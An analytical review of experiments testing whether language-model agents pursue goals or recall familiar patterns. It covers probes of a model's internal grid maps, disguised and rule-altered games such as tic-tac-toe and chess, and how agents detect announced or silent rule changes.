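Even if the model did prefer the path with the key, that wouldn't conflict with the stated goal, because both paths were equally short. An agent that cares only about the goal still has to choose one of them. Amin and Singh resolved a similar ambiguity by rearranging the walls. The equivalent here would be to lengthen the path with the key one step at a time and see when the model stops taking it.

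Arghal and colleagues also write that the bias towards the key lowered the success rate, from 75.5% to 71.4%. These percentages match 98 pairs of runs, with 74 successes without the key and 70 with it. If we treat the two groups as independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the key's effect runs from a drop of about 16 percentage points to a rise of 8. Accuracy rose from 74.3% to 76.0%, which is also well within the range of chance, so the experiment doesn't show whether the key helped or hurt.

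### Decoding the model's map of the grid

An agent that has the goal can still make a wrong move if it misreads the grid. Everitt and colleagues handled a similar problem by testing the model's abilities separately. Arghal and colleagues instead looked inside the model for the misreading.

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called *activations*, which it updates layer by layer. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some fact from these activations. Here the probe received the coordinates of one cell and the activations at the last three tokens of the prompt, just before the model began to reason. It predicted whether the cell contained the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. Repeating this for every cell produced a decoded map.

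The probe labelled about 70% of cells correctly, compared with at most 39% for a simpler, linear probe. The maps were blurry, with several cells around the goal's true position labelled as the goal. According to the conference poster by Arghal and colleagues, the probe's top prediction for the agent's or the goal's position was exactly right at least 80% of the time in the smallest grids, but at most 40% of the time in the largest. The average prediction was less than two steps off even in the largest grids. The maps' accuracy fell from 75% before the model reasoned to 60% afterwards, perhaps because the activations by then encoded more about the next move than about the layout.

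The team then calculated the best moves on each decoded map and compared them with the moves that the model actually made. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the true grid were optimal on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues infer that a substantial fraction of failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid and not from a lack of goal-directedness. The share varied a good deal with wall density:

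| Wall density | Moves correct in the true grid | Moves correct on the decoded map | Wrong moves that were optimal on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 100% | 94.6% | – |
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| 1.0 | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

The decoded map accounts for most errors in sparse grids, where the model made few, and for a minority in mazes, where it made the most. The 57.9% is an average across the five grid sizes, not weighted by number of errors. If every density had contributed the same number of moves, the table would imply that about 51% of all wrong moves were optimal on the decoded map. The true figure is probably lower, because mazes have longer paths and therefore contribute more moves.

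Some of these matches would also occur by chance. With few walls, about half of all moves are optimal for a goal in a random position, so many mistaken moves would be optimal even on an irrelevant map. The 88.4% at low density is well above half, which is some evidence for the team's explanation. The 37.4% in mazes is harder to judge without a control, such as a map with the same number of errors in random places.

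At every grid size, the model's moves fitted the true grid slightly better than the decoded map, averaging 86.9% against 82.5%. One would expect the opposite if the model acted on the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, between 61.1% and 86.6% were correct in the true grid, depending on its size. In the largest grids, about 60% of the moves that were wrong on one map were correct on the other, whichever map they were wrong on. One might see this if the decoded map were just a noisy copy of the true grid.

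Arghal and colleagues attribute the poorer fit to their method, which reduces a blurry map to a single position for the agent and another for the goal. When they allowed three, five or ten candidate positions, the decoded maps fitted the moves better than the true grid did. Allowing several positions is a reasonable way to represent uncertainty, but it also makes the test easier to pass, because more moves can count as optimal with each extra position.

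A separate probe used the model's activations to predict its next ten moves all at once. The probe got the next move right 66.5% of the time with activations from after the model had reasoned, compared with 41.5% with those from before. For longer sequences, the activations from before reasoning worked better. With these, the probe predicted the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. But real routes contain straight stretches, so a probe that had learned only to repeat the same direction would also beat random guessing. The result suggests that the model had some information about its route before it began to reason, though probably not a detailed plan.

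### Does the map guide the moves?

A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test whether the model used what the probe found, Arghal and colleagues moved the agent or the goal in a 7×7 grid so that a different move became correct. They recorded the model's activations on the altered grid and inserted them while the model was working on the original one. If the inserted activations contained the map that guided the model, its move should have changed.

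The researchers replaced the model's activations at a single layer in 456 runs, and the move never changed. These runs covered three layers, including the one the maps had been decoded from, and four places in the text. The move did change when they replaced the activations at all layers together, either at the grid's tokens or just before the answer. But replacing every layer at the grid's tokens is close to showing the model a different grid, so it reveals little about an internal map.

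The failure at single layers doesn't prove that the model ignores the map, because the same information may be available elsewhere. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, studied a different model that had to write several pieces of code in order. Their evidence suggests that it keeps rereading the task description and comparing it with what it has already written, instead of carrying a stored goal forward. When they changed what certain components retrieved from the description, the model switched to the substituted task about 94% of the time. If GPT-OSS-20B rereads the grid in a similar way, it would have many chances to recover the original map after a change at one layer. It might also repeatedly look up its goal in the prompt.

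In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) give better evidence that models can use internal maps. They told models, for example, that Alice has a daughter Beth and that Beth has a daughter Carol. They then replaced the activations for Beth's name with those for the name of Eve, who belonged to another family. The models answered as if Eve were Alice's daughter and Carol's mother, so the edit had changed their conclusions in a predictable way. These models mostly stored relationships as links between pairs rather than as positions in a single coordinate system. If the same is true of grids, a probe for coordinates may be testing for the wrong kind of map.

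The follow-up by Okcu and colleagues gives more reason to distinguish the information a model has from the information it acts on. They used GPT-OSS-20B again, mostly in a single 9×9 grid with a key and a door. In a separate four-room experiment, they trained two probes of the same kind on the same activations. The probe trained to predict the optimal move was right 96.0% of the time, while the one trained to predict the model's own move was right only 45.4% of the time. The activations apparently contained enough information to choose well, even where the model chose badly.

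In three cases the model walked into a wall even though, when asked separately, it correctly answered that the way was blocked. The separate question may have prompted it to work out something it hadn't considered when it chose the move. But the information it needed was in its input, so an inability to read the grid doesn't explain these errors.

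## Is the agent playing the changed game or remembering the familiar one?

Arghal and colleagues generated their mazes at random, so GPT-OSS-20B could not have remembered the way through them. But a pretraining corpus very likely contains strategy guides, recorded games and forum discussions for chess and tic-tac-toe. A model that has learned enough of this material may play well by recalling what people did in similar positions, even if it doesn't have the goal of winning or understand why a move wins.

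A player can do quite well by pattern matching. *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026) introduces KinGPT, a very small language model (25 million parameters) that can only do chess puzzles. On a large sample of beginner puzzles, it beat recent open-source language models trained on chess.

Two kinds of variant can test for recall. A *disguised variant* keeps the rules of a familiar game but changes its names or symbols, so remembered positions no longer match what the agent reads. A *counterfactual variant* keeps the names and symbols but changes a rule, so the remembered best move is wrong.

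### One position, three versions

Suppose the agent plays X in tic-tac-toe and it is X's turn. The numbers matter only for the disguised version.

| 2 (O) | 7 | 6 (O) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 (X) | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 (X) |

In the ordinary game, X has to take the top-middle square, or O completes the top row. Anyone who has seen a few games knows this block.

The disguised version removes the grid and keeps the numbers. The players take turns to claim a number from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that sum to 15 wins. This is the same game, because the rows, columns and diagonals of the grid are exactly the sets of three numbers that sum to 15. Suppose the agent holds 5 and 8, and its opponent holds 2 and 6. An agent that pursues the win works out that the opponent needs 7, and takes it. An agent that remembers only grids of X's and O's would have to guess, and would pick 7 about one time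 in five. But an agent that recognises the puzzle can also find 7 by translating the numbers back into a grid and recalling the block. Choosing 7 is therefore evidence that the agent isn't relying on memory of how the game looks, but it does little to show whether the agent is remembering the game itself.

The counterfactual version returns to the grid, but three in a row now loses. According to *Move first, and become unbeatable* (2022), the first player should open in the centre and then answer every move with the square directly opposite. Opening in a corner or on an edge loses against good play. The centre is also a popular opening in the ordinary game, so the first move can't distinguish recall from goal pursuit, but X's next move from the position in the table can. O has just taken the top-right corner, so X should take the bottom-left one, which holds the draw. Blocking in the top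 middle, as X would in the ordinary game, loses. It uses up a square that O couldn't safely take, and O replies in the bottom-left corner. X then has to fill two of the last three squares, and any two of them complete a line for X.

A wrong move here could also come from an agent that accepts the new rule but plays badly. No square loses immediately, so X has to look several moves ahead. Three of the five free squares lose against good play (top middle, middle left and bottom middle), and the other two draw. A weak player would probably spread its errors over the three losing squares, while an agent playing from memory would keep choosing the top middle. An easier position, where X already holds two squares of an open row, can serve as a capability control because X only has to understand the new rule to avoid the third square.

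### Altered tasks since 2023

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) ran an early, broad version of this comparison by giving GPT-4 and three other models 11 familiar tasks, each with a changed condition. In the chess task, the models had to judge whether a four-move opening was legal after the knights and bishops had swapped starting squares. A knight's first move in a normal game is often to f3, but no knight can reach f3 in one move from the new squares. In SET, a card game, three cards normally match if each attribute is the same on all of them or different on all of them. The altered rule instead required exactly two of the cards to have the same number of symbols. Other tasks included adding in base 9 and running programs in a version of Python that counts from one instead of zero.

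A model might fail such a task because it misread the new condition. Wu and colleagues therefore added simple comprehension checks, such as asking where the knights and bishops now start. GPT-4 usually passed these checks but still did substantially worse on the altered tasks than on the originals. For some models, addition accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Including up to 16 worked examples in the prompt narrowed the gap in addition but didn't close it.

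The models added better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are rarer but closer to base 10. This suggests that memory helped them. But most scores on the altered tasks were better than chance, and models that did well on the original tasks tended to do well on the altered ones. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum. They also acknowledged that some altered tasks may simply be harder. Base 11, for example, has an extra digit.

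Later models made the same kind of mistake. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested 11 models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 variants with different answers. The best models were almost perfect on the originals but did much worse on the variants, often because they reproduced the original puzzle's solution.

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) removed the trick from 30 well-known riddles. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so counting the days is enough to explain it. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 84.9% on the originals and 50.7% on the altered versions. People averaged 50.5% on the originals and 80.5% on the altered versions, so the altered riddles weren't inherently harder. To measure memorisation, the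 team also gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version, which general weakness would not explain.

None of the models in the riddle experiment used extended reasoning, which might have helped. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, prompts that asked for structured thinking improved the results but didn't close the gap. But reasoning can also lead a model back to the familiar problem. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a version of the Fibonacci rabbit puzzle with permanently infertile rabbits. A model without extended reasoning correctly answered that the population stays constant. A reasoning model rejected that interpretation as trivial, treated the infertility as temporary, and calculated the usual growth.

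Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026) came across a similar case by accident in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*. The written rules of a trading game called farmers omitted two rules that common sense would suggest, so a player who acquired one commodity lost any other kind already held. When the models had to work out the next state of the game, they behaved as though the missing rules were there. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this even though it could point out the omission when the researchers asked whether the rules contained mistakes.

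### Chess positions at three distances from the training data

Nobody outside the companies knows exactly which chess positions their models have trained on. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, estimated familiarity from a database of more than 2.7 million games between strong players. They built three sets of 500 positions:

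- *Familiar* positions occur at least 1,000 times in the database, mostly in well-studied openings.
- *Intermediate* positions come from ten random legal moves by each side and don't occur in the database, though they still resemble the early part of a game.
- *Unfamiliar* positions have both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

Each model received a position as a line of text and had to recommend the best move. The chess engine Stockfish then measured how much the move worsened the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn. Pleiss and colleagues capped the loss at 1,000 and gave the same score to illegal moves. The table shows the average loss, with the share of illegal moves in brackets:

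| Model | Familiar | Intermediate | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 14 (0.2%) | 207 (8.2%) | 729 (51.6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking off | 35 (2.2%) | 434 (17.0%) | 830 (72.0%) |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 56 (3.0%) | 441 (21.0%) | 838 (65.0%) |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 9 (0%) | 70 (0%) | 287 (12.4%) |

The GPT-5 figures come from a second analysis, which used a different notation for the models' moves and found the same pattern. In the unfamiliar positions, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning did no better than random legal play, even when only its legal moves were counted.

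Any player may find it harder to choose a good move in an unfamiliar position. Pleiss and colleagues put more weight on the illegal moves because the rules are the same in every position. Someone who knows how a bishop moves should need more time in an unfamiliar position, but shouldn't start moving the bishop like a rook.

However, the player to move was in check in 54% of the unfamiliar positions and only 0.4% of the familiar ones. Most moves are illegal for a player in check, and these positions accounted for 57% to 97% of each model's illegal moves on unfamiliar boards. Familiarity still seems to matter, since the rate of illegal moves also rose among positions without check, from 32.7% in intermediate positions to 51.7% in unfamiliar ones for GPT-4o. Claude's figure has a further problem, because the researchers limited its answers to 1,024 tokens and 200 of its 500 answers on unfamiliar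 boards reached the limit. Without those answers, its rate of illegal moves was 54.3%.

Chess960 would be a milder start-state perturbation. It shuffles the pieces on the back row, which makes memorised openings useless but keeps the goal of the game, as *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) explains. The resulting positions can arise in real play, so they would be easier to match with ordinary positions of similar difficulty.

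With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 used about 3,400 tokens per familiar position and 17,000 per unfamiliar one. Its average loss fell by 77% in familiar positions and 65% in unfamiliar ones. Pleiss and colleagues suggest that reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation, partly because the ratio of unfamiliar to familiar loss rose from 16 to 25. But this ratio grew because the loss in familiar positions became tiny. In unfamiliar positions, reasoning cut illegal moves from 65% to about 12%. Better recall can hardly explain this improvement, since almost certainly nobody had ever played those positions.

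### Tic-tac-toe and Nim in disguise

*Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (Rada and Lisý, 2026) reports a rather different result. Nine models played disguised versions of tic-tac-toe against an opponent that never makes a mistake, with 100 games for each version. The mildest disguise replaced X and O with B and W and left out the game's name. Another was the number game with a target of 15, and a third added 5 to every number, raising the target to 30. In the last, players had to cross a river 15 units wide in exactly three jumps, and each could claim any jump length that was still free.

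A move counted as optimal if perfect play allowed it, and positions in which every move was optimal didn't count. Rada and Lisý also checked how often summaries of the models' reasoning named tic-tac-toe. For five of the models, the table gives the percentage of optimal moves, with the percentage of summaries that named the game in brackets:

| Model | Ordinary | B and W | Sum to 15 | Sum to 30 | River story |
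|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 88.0 | 87.1 (83) | 88.8 (93) | 78.5 (42) | 84.4 (48) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.6 | 95.0 (100) | 99.1 (92) | 99.1 (26) | 70.3 (19) |
| Qwen 3.5 | 94.9 | 95.6 (100) | 100 (100) | 98.6 (63) | 72.1 (44) |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.1 | 97.1 (49) | 100 (58) | 99.5 (44) | 99.1 (71) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 100 (98) | 100 (99) | 100 (83) | 100 (98) |

The nine models and four disguises give 36 comparisons with the ordinary game. In 31 of them, the share of optimal moves rose, stayed the same or fell by less than five percentage points. The five exceptions all involved the smaller models on the two hardest disguises.

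The models often recognised the game, so they may have translated it back into tic-tac-toe and played from memory. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's results are the best evidence that this isn't the whole explanation. When the target was 30, only 26% of its summaries named tic-tac-toe, yet 99.1% of its moves were optimal. It may have recognised the game more often than it mentioned it. Rada and Lisý could test this further by comparing moves whose summaries named the game with moves whose summaries didn't.

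Several models did better at the number game than at ordinary tic-tac-toe. Rada and Lisý attribute this to the fame of magic squares, the number grids on which the game is based. Sums may also be easier for a language model to check than lines on a grid, which would explain why three of the smaller models still did better than at ordinary tic-tac-toe when the target sum was 30.

The other game was Nim. Players take stones from piles, and in this version whoever takes the last stone loses. The disguised versions replaced the piles with light bulbs that players dim, had players add stones instead of removing them, or recast the game as a story about characters fleeing danger. The three strongest models played optimally or nearly optimally in every version. Performance dropped most when players added stones, but even then GPT-OSS 120B, the weakest, chose optimally 91.7% of the time, compared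 with 98.0% in the ordinary game.

GPT-5.4 used about 800 tokens per move in ordinary tic-tac-toe and 3,600 when the game was disguised as the river story, so it apparently had to do more work to reach the same move.

Disguises can also reduce performance more when the game is complicated. Świechowski and colleagues gave models the formal rules of 35 games and asked for the exact state after five rounds of moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 73.4% of the states completely right with the original names, 64.3% with random strings in their place, and 52.3% with unrelated words such as "chair" and "forest". GPT-OSS 120B fell from 38.9% with the original names to 7.9% with random strings and 1.4% with unrelated words. Random strings may have been less harmful because they have no meanings to interfere with the rules.

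### Why the results are compatible

Pleiss and colleagues found that play collapsed as chess positions became less familiar, while Rada and Lisý found that it mostly survived when tic-tac-toe was disguised. These findings are compatible. A model that recognises the disguised game can use everything it knows about tic-tac-toe, but recognising chess doesn't give it a remembered move for a board of randomly scattered pieces.

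Tic-tac-toe is also small enough that a model can work out good moves without remembering them, if it reasons for long enough. In larger games, it may struggle even when the game is familiar and undisguised. Three of the models that were nearly perfect at tic-tac-toe, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2, lost all ten of their Connect Four games against a moderately strong search program.

The conditions favoured the tic-tac-toe players too. Rada and Lisý listed the legal moves and set reasoning effort to high wherever they could. The chess models had to work out the legal moves themselves, most with as little reasoning as their settings allowed. GPT-5's results with moderate reasoning suggest that low reasoning effort accounts for much of the difference. Access to a list of legal moves isn't enough to prevent failures. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), models could request such a list while playing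 whole games, but they still lost through failures to follow instructions, at rates of 71.9% for non-reasoning models and 24.4% for reasoning models.

### What a failure or a success supports

An agent that fails on a variant may be playing from memory, or it may be unable to play the new version. The altered riddles point to memory, because people found them easier than the originals and the models' errors followed what they had memorised. The chess results are more ambiguous, because the unfamiliar positions were probably also harder. Failure doesn't show that the agent lacks the goal in either case, just as a person used to driving on the right may turn into the wrong lane in Britain while trying to get home safely.

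Combining a disguise with a rule change can help show whether an agent plays badly because it is remembering the familiar game or because it is weak at the new one. In the number game, the experimenter could announce that the first player to hold three numbers that sum to 15 loses. This is the counterfactual version of tic-tac-toe, in which three in a row loses, without the familiar grid. If the agent plays it well but still blocks its opponent's lines when it sees the grid, the grid is probably triggering remembered moves. If it plays both versions badly, it may be unable to look far enough ahead.

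Success on a counterfactual variant is good evidence against recall, because an agent playing from memory would usually choose the old move. But as in the maze with the moved target, a model that only applies the rules in its prompt would succeed about as often as one that pursues winning as a goal.

Success therefore shows that the agent can use the stated rules flexibly, as we would expect if it were pursuing the goal. It doesn't show that the agent has a standing goal, because the sentence that changes the rule also specifies what counts as losing. In games with invented rules, the agent can't rely on remembering a familiar game, but the same limitation applies if the prompt states how to win.

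## Does it matter whether the agent is told about the change?

In the altered version of tic-tac-toe, the prompt includes the new rule that three in a row loses. The Atari agents could not be told about changes because they saw only the screen. With a language model, the experimenter can choose how much to reveal, and this choice affects which abilities the test measures, even if the game and the change stay the same.

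Suppose the blue key has always opened a door, and now only the green key does. The experimenter can announce exactly that, warn the agent that some rule will change, or say nothing.

| What the prompt says | What success requires | What failure can mean |
|---|---|---|
| The green key now opens the door | Reading the new rule and acting on it | The agent misread the rule, fell back on the old one, or couldn't carry out the new plan |
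| One of the rules will change | Knowing the old rules, searching for the difference, then acting on it | The agent never learned the old rules, searched in the wrong places or gave up too early, or failed after finding the change |
| Nothing | Noticing an unexpected result, suspecting a new rule, then searching and acting | The agent never encountered the change, took the surprise for an accident, or failed at a later step |

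In all three conditions, failure can also mean that the agent doesn't pursue the goal. But failure has more alternative explanations when the prompt contains less information about the change.

### Playing with and without the rules

*OdysseyArena* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests how much it helps an agent to be told the rules by running four simulated tasks with and without a statement of them. In one task, Turn On Lights, the agent has 200 moves to switch on every light in a network. A light responds only if a hidden condition holds, for instance that light 2 is on and light 1 is off. Otherwise the agent gets an uninformative failure message. The conditions differ between tasks but stay fixed within each one, so the agent has to discover rules but doesn't have to notice that a familiar rule has stopped working.

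The other tasks were installing compatible packages until a software project runs, operating a power grid for 120 days, and trading stocks whose prices depend on hidden factors. The table gives profit for the trading task and success rates for the others, first with the rules hidden and then with them stated. People played only with the rules hidden.

| Task | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5 | People |
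|---|---|---|---|
| Turn On Lights | 44% → 100% | 28% → 100% | 82% |
| Software packages | 66% → 97% | 63% → 97% | 78% |
| Power grid | 30% → 17% | 23% → 13% | 25% |
| Stock trading (profit) | 68% → 135% | 17% → 132% | 93% |

Both models played Turn On Lights perfectly once they had the rules, so their failures without the rules must have come from having to discover them. Xu and colleagues also read 47 of Gemini's failed runs and found poor exploration in 38, trouble using information from earlier in the run in 27, and poor planning in only two (a run could have more than one problem). For example, if light 3 responds just after the agent has switched on light 2, the agent may conclude that light 3 depends only on light 2 and overlook light 1.

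By contrast, stating the rules didn't help either model run the power grid. Wind and solar output there rises and falls in hidden cycles of 15 to 25 days, and the run ends early if the agent misses demand or overspends three days in a row. The apparent drop to 17% may be chance, because the scores with stated rules seem to come from a single run of each of the 30 tasks, and 17% is only five successes. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 11% to 20%. Still, knowing the rules clearly wasn't enough. An agent that failed a task like this after a silent change might have identified the change correctly and still been unable to use it.

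### Knowing that a change is coming

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested the intermediate condition in 43 small grid worlds. The player first explores a world freely, with no score, and can reset it at any time. The player then enters a second version of the world, in which one rule changes partway through. The player is told in advance that a rule will change, but not which one or when. When the player spots a difference, they press a button and then pick the frame in which it first appeared.

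Picking the correct frame, or the one just before it, earns 1 point, and any earlier frame earns 0. Late answers earn partial credit. Under the scoring formula, a frame twice as far into the game as the correct one earns 0.71, and an extremely late one earns about 0.20.

Claude Opus 4.6, the best model tested, averaged 19.8% on change detection. It did better on the other two tasks in the same worlds, scoring 44.2% at predicting a hidden part of the grid and 55.8% at reaching a target arrangement. The human benchmark across all three tasks was 90.2%. This is the 80th-percentile score among 20 attempts at each problem, so it represents an attentive player rather than the average participant. People also outscored the study's original five models on change detection alone.

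A player who always waited until long after the change and then picked the latest frame would score about the same as Claude's average. Claude's average more likely combines some good answers with many zeros, but it doesn't show whether Claude raised false alarms or noticed nothing.

Some of the difficulty probably began during exploration, because a player who has never seen a rule operate can't tell that it has changed. People triggered an average of 92.5% of a world's rules while exploring, compared with 69% to 83% for the original five models. People also reset the world more often and tended to repeat similar actions afterwards, which is a sensible way to check whether an action always has the same effect. Claude 4 Sonnet didn't reset at all in 31 of the 43 worlds.

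Knowing the rules is not enough either, because a player also has to act in ways that would expose a change. Warrier and colleagues also tested a program that had the exact code of each world but chose its actions at random, and it scored below people on change detection.

### A key that silently stops working

In *EvoBelief*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave agents no warning that the task would change. They used MiniGrid, a set of simple grid games. The agent has 24 moves to pick up a key, open a locked door and lift a box in the room behind it. There are three keys. The red key matches the door but never opens it. The blue key works in episodes 1 to 20, and the green key in episodes 21 to 40.

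In the basic game, the agent only has to find the right key. Two harder versions each add another hidden rule that goes against ordinary expectations. In one, the box can be lifted only when the door is shut and the agent's hands are empty. In the other, the key unlocks the door without opening it, and the agent has to put the key down before opening the door.

All the agents used Claude Haiku 4.5, with different software around it. Frozen WM (for "world model") relies on pretrained expectation. It asks the model to predict what each possible action would do, and carries nothing over from one episode to the next. WorldEvolver stores past events and updates its stored knowledge when a prediction fails. EvoBelief turns surprises into hypotheses, such as "using the door while holding the green key opens it", and spends some of its moves on testing them. A hypothesis can guide later plans only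 after it has gained support in at least two episodes, and it loses that status if later results contradict it. (How much contrary evidence should make an agent abandon a rule is a separate question.)

The table shows the percentage of successful episodes before and after the switch, with 60 episodes behind each figure:

| Agent | Basic game | Box needs a shut door | Door opens in two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
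| Frozen WM | 48 → 50 | 0 → 0 | 2 → 0 |
| WorldEvolver | 20 → 27 | 0 → 0 | 7 → 17 |
| EvoBelief | 83 → 78 | 62 → 95 | 78 → 82 |

Frozen WM's score in the basic game stayed steady because the agent couldn't detect the switch, not because it coped with the change or ignored it. The agent starts every episode with no memory of the blue key, so in both halves it faces a door and three keys, and the one that works doesn't match the door's colour. Only an agent that remembers earlier episodes could notice a silent change between them.

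The model didn't always get stuck on the matching key, either. In one episode of the shut-door version, a simpler agent without the prediction step tried the red key on the door three times, moved on to the other keys, and got through with the blue one on its fourteenth move. It then tried three times to lift the box but never shut the door.

EvoBelief's averages also hide what happened at the switch. In one run of the shut-door version, the rule about the blue key failed in episodes 21 and 22. The agent succeeded again in episode 24, and the rule about the green key passed its tests in episode 26. Such a brief failure barely changes an average over 20 episodes. The rise from 62% to 95% probably came from what the agent had already learned about the box, which was still true after the switch. To measure how an agent responds to a silent change, an experimenter has to look at the first few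 episodes after it.

Without deliberate experiments, the agent's success in the two harder versions fell from 79% to 0.4%, because the rules it needed never gained enough support to guide its plans.

However, much of this success is due to code outside the model, which schedules the experiments, counts the evidence and withdraws rules. The model that proposes moves is never shown those rules or told when the code has replaced its move. The experiment shows that a system built around a language model can detect an unannounced change and recover from it, but not that Claude Haiku would do so unaided.

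Some changes are harder to notice than a key that stops working. In *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems*, Mishra, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) had three language models learn the hidden rules of a business database, where editing one field can alter others. Without telling the models, they then modified one rule, added another and later switched one off. All three models learned the modified rule and the new one, but none gave up the rule that had been switched off, even though they could also read the definitions of the active rules.

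The removed rule had recalculated a total whenever the quantity or unit cost changed, so the only sign of its removal in the database's behaviour was a total that stayed the same. To notice this, a model would have had to edit one of those fields again and expect the total to change. The experiment included only one change of each type, so it can't establish that removed rules are generally harder to detect.

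### Finding a change when asked

An agent can be capable of finding a change and still not look for it. Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026), in *BLINDTOCHANGE*, tested for this in models that search the web. They wrote two questions about each recent event, one direct and one indirect. For the death of the computer scientist Tony Hoare in March 2026, for example, the direct question is whether he is alive. The indirect question is which veteran British computer scientists could write a foreword to a book, with no mention of Hoare. A model fails the indirect question if it recommends him.

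The events were deaths and departures from office, all after the models' training data ended. When models used their providers' own search tools at high reasoning effort, accuracy was typically 27.5 percentage points lower on deaths and 15 points lower on departures if the question didn't mention the person. At low effort, the gaps were 40.5 and 18.7 points. Phukan and colleagues suggest that models check officeholders more readily because officeholders change routinely.

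The researchers also ran the models with a shared search tool so that they could see every search. At low effort, GPT-5.4 was right about 99.5% of the deaths when asked directly, but avoided recommending the dead person only 35.5% of the time. At high effort, the figures were 100% and 94.5%. Across the models, nearly all the improvement came from searching for the relevant fact more often. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and effort, at least three-quarters of the failures on deaths occurred when the model made no search that could have revealed the death.

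The prompt in these runs included the current date, the model's knowledge cutoff date, and an instruction to search before answering questions that might be time-sensitive. This resembles a warning that something may have changed, yet many models still didn't check. The direct question is more helpful than such a warning but less helpful than an announcement, because it identifies the fact to check without indicating that it has changed.

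These tasks involve recommendations rather than moves towards a target in a game. But in a game too, an agent that keeps using an outdated rule may be able to discover the new one if a question directs it there.

### Changes the agent never encounters

Suppose a maze has a west door and an east door, both of which lead to the target, and the agent always uses the west door. An experimenter changes which key opens the east door without telling the agent. The agent reaches the target in all 100 runs before the change and all 100 runs after it. These results don't show whether the agent adapts well to new rules or pays no attention to them, because it never used the east door.

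Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, call this a dormant change. They study simulated machines with hidden faults, such as a robot with a weakened joint that its current task doesn't use. Let π be the agent's current policy. A change is dormant if every possible sequence of observations and actions has the same probability under the old and new rules:

P(sequence | π, old rules) = P(sequence | π, new rules)

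The agent then can't learn about the change unless it departs from its ordinary behaviour. The experimenter also learns nothing about whether the agent is pursuing the target or repeating a memorised route. The agent would carry on as before in either case, so the likelihood ratio between the two explanations is exactly 1.

An agent whose only goal is to reach the target has no reason to test the east door while the west door works, because testing takes moves. Failing to discover a dormant change is therefore not a mistake. A warning that some rule will change may make the test worthwhile, so an agent with the same goal can reasonably explore more when warned.

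Whether a change stays dormant depends on the player as well as the game. Warrier and colleagues ran a random player in their 43 altered worlds for up to 1,000 steps per attempt. It triggered the change in 80% of attempts on average, including every attempt in 24 of the worlds and none in two. A more purposeful player might trigger the change sooner, or might settle into a routine that avoids it.

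Before running their test, Phukan and colleagues put each indirect question to a model three times with search switched off, and kept the question only if the model recommended the outdated person every time. When the model later left that person out, it had therefore probably discovered the change rather than chosen someone else by chance.

In a game without randomness, the experimenter can run a similar check by recording the agent's moves in the original game and replaying them in the altered one. If every observation is the same, the agent could not have noticed the change in that run, and the run should not count as a success or a failure. If the observations differ, the first difference shows the earliest move at which the agent could have noticed.

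### What the gap between told and untold performance measures

If an agent does well when the prompt announces a change and badly when it doesn't, the difference can separate detecting the change from acting on it. In the simplest case:

success when untold = probability of finding the change × success when told

Suppose a hypothetical agent succeeds in 90% of games when it is told about the change and in 54% when it isn't. It then finds the change by itself in 0.54 ÷ 0.90 = 60% of the games where it isn't told. This assumes that the agent can't succeed without finding the change, that looking for it uses up no moves the agent needs later, and that being told doesn't affect its play in any other way.

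These assumptions are roughly plausible for Turn On Lights, if we treat hidden rules as equivalent to changed ones. GPT-5's scores of 28% and 100% would then mean that it discovered enough of the rules in about 28% of runs. In the power-grid task, the same calculation gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview an impossible probability of 1.8, so either chance affected the scores or an assumption is wrong.

A third condition, in which the agent is warned of a change but not told what it is, would further divide the performance gap between announced and unannounced changes. The difference between announcing the change and only warning of it reflects how hard it is to search for the change. The difference between warning the agent and telling it nothing reflects whether it starts to search at all. None of these experiments compared all three conditions in the same game.

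GPT-5 had the same task, switching on all the lights, with and without the rules. Only its knowledge of how to do so differed, so a large gap between the two conditions is not evidence that the agent lacks the goal.

A small gap, or a high score after an announcement, is not strong evidence of a goal either, because an announcement can act as an instruction. If an agent is told in the prompt that the green key now opens the door, it will pick up that key whether its goal is to get the box or it simply acts on whatever the latest sentence mentions. In the experiment by Warrier and colleagues, the warning came with an explicit objective to find the change.

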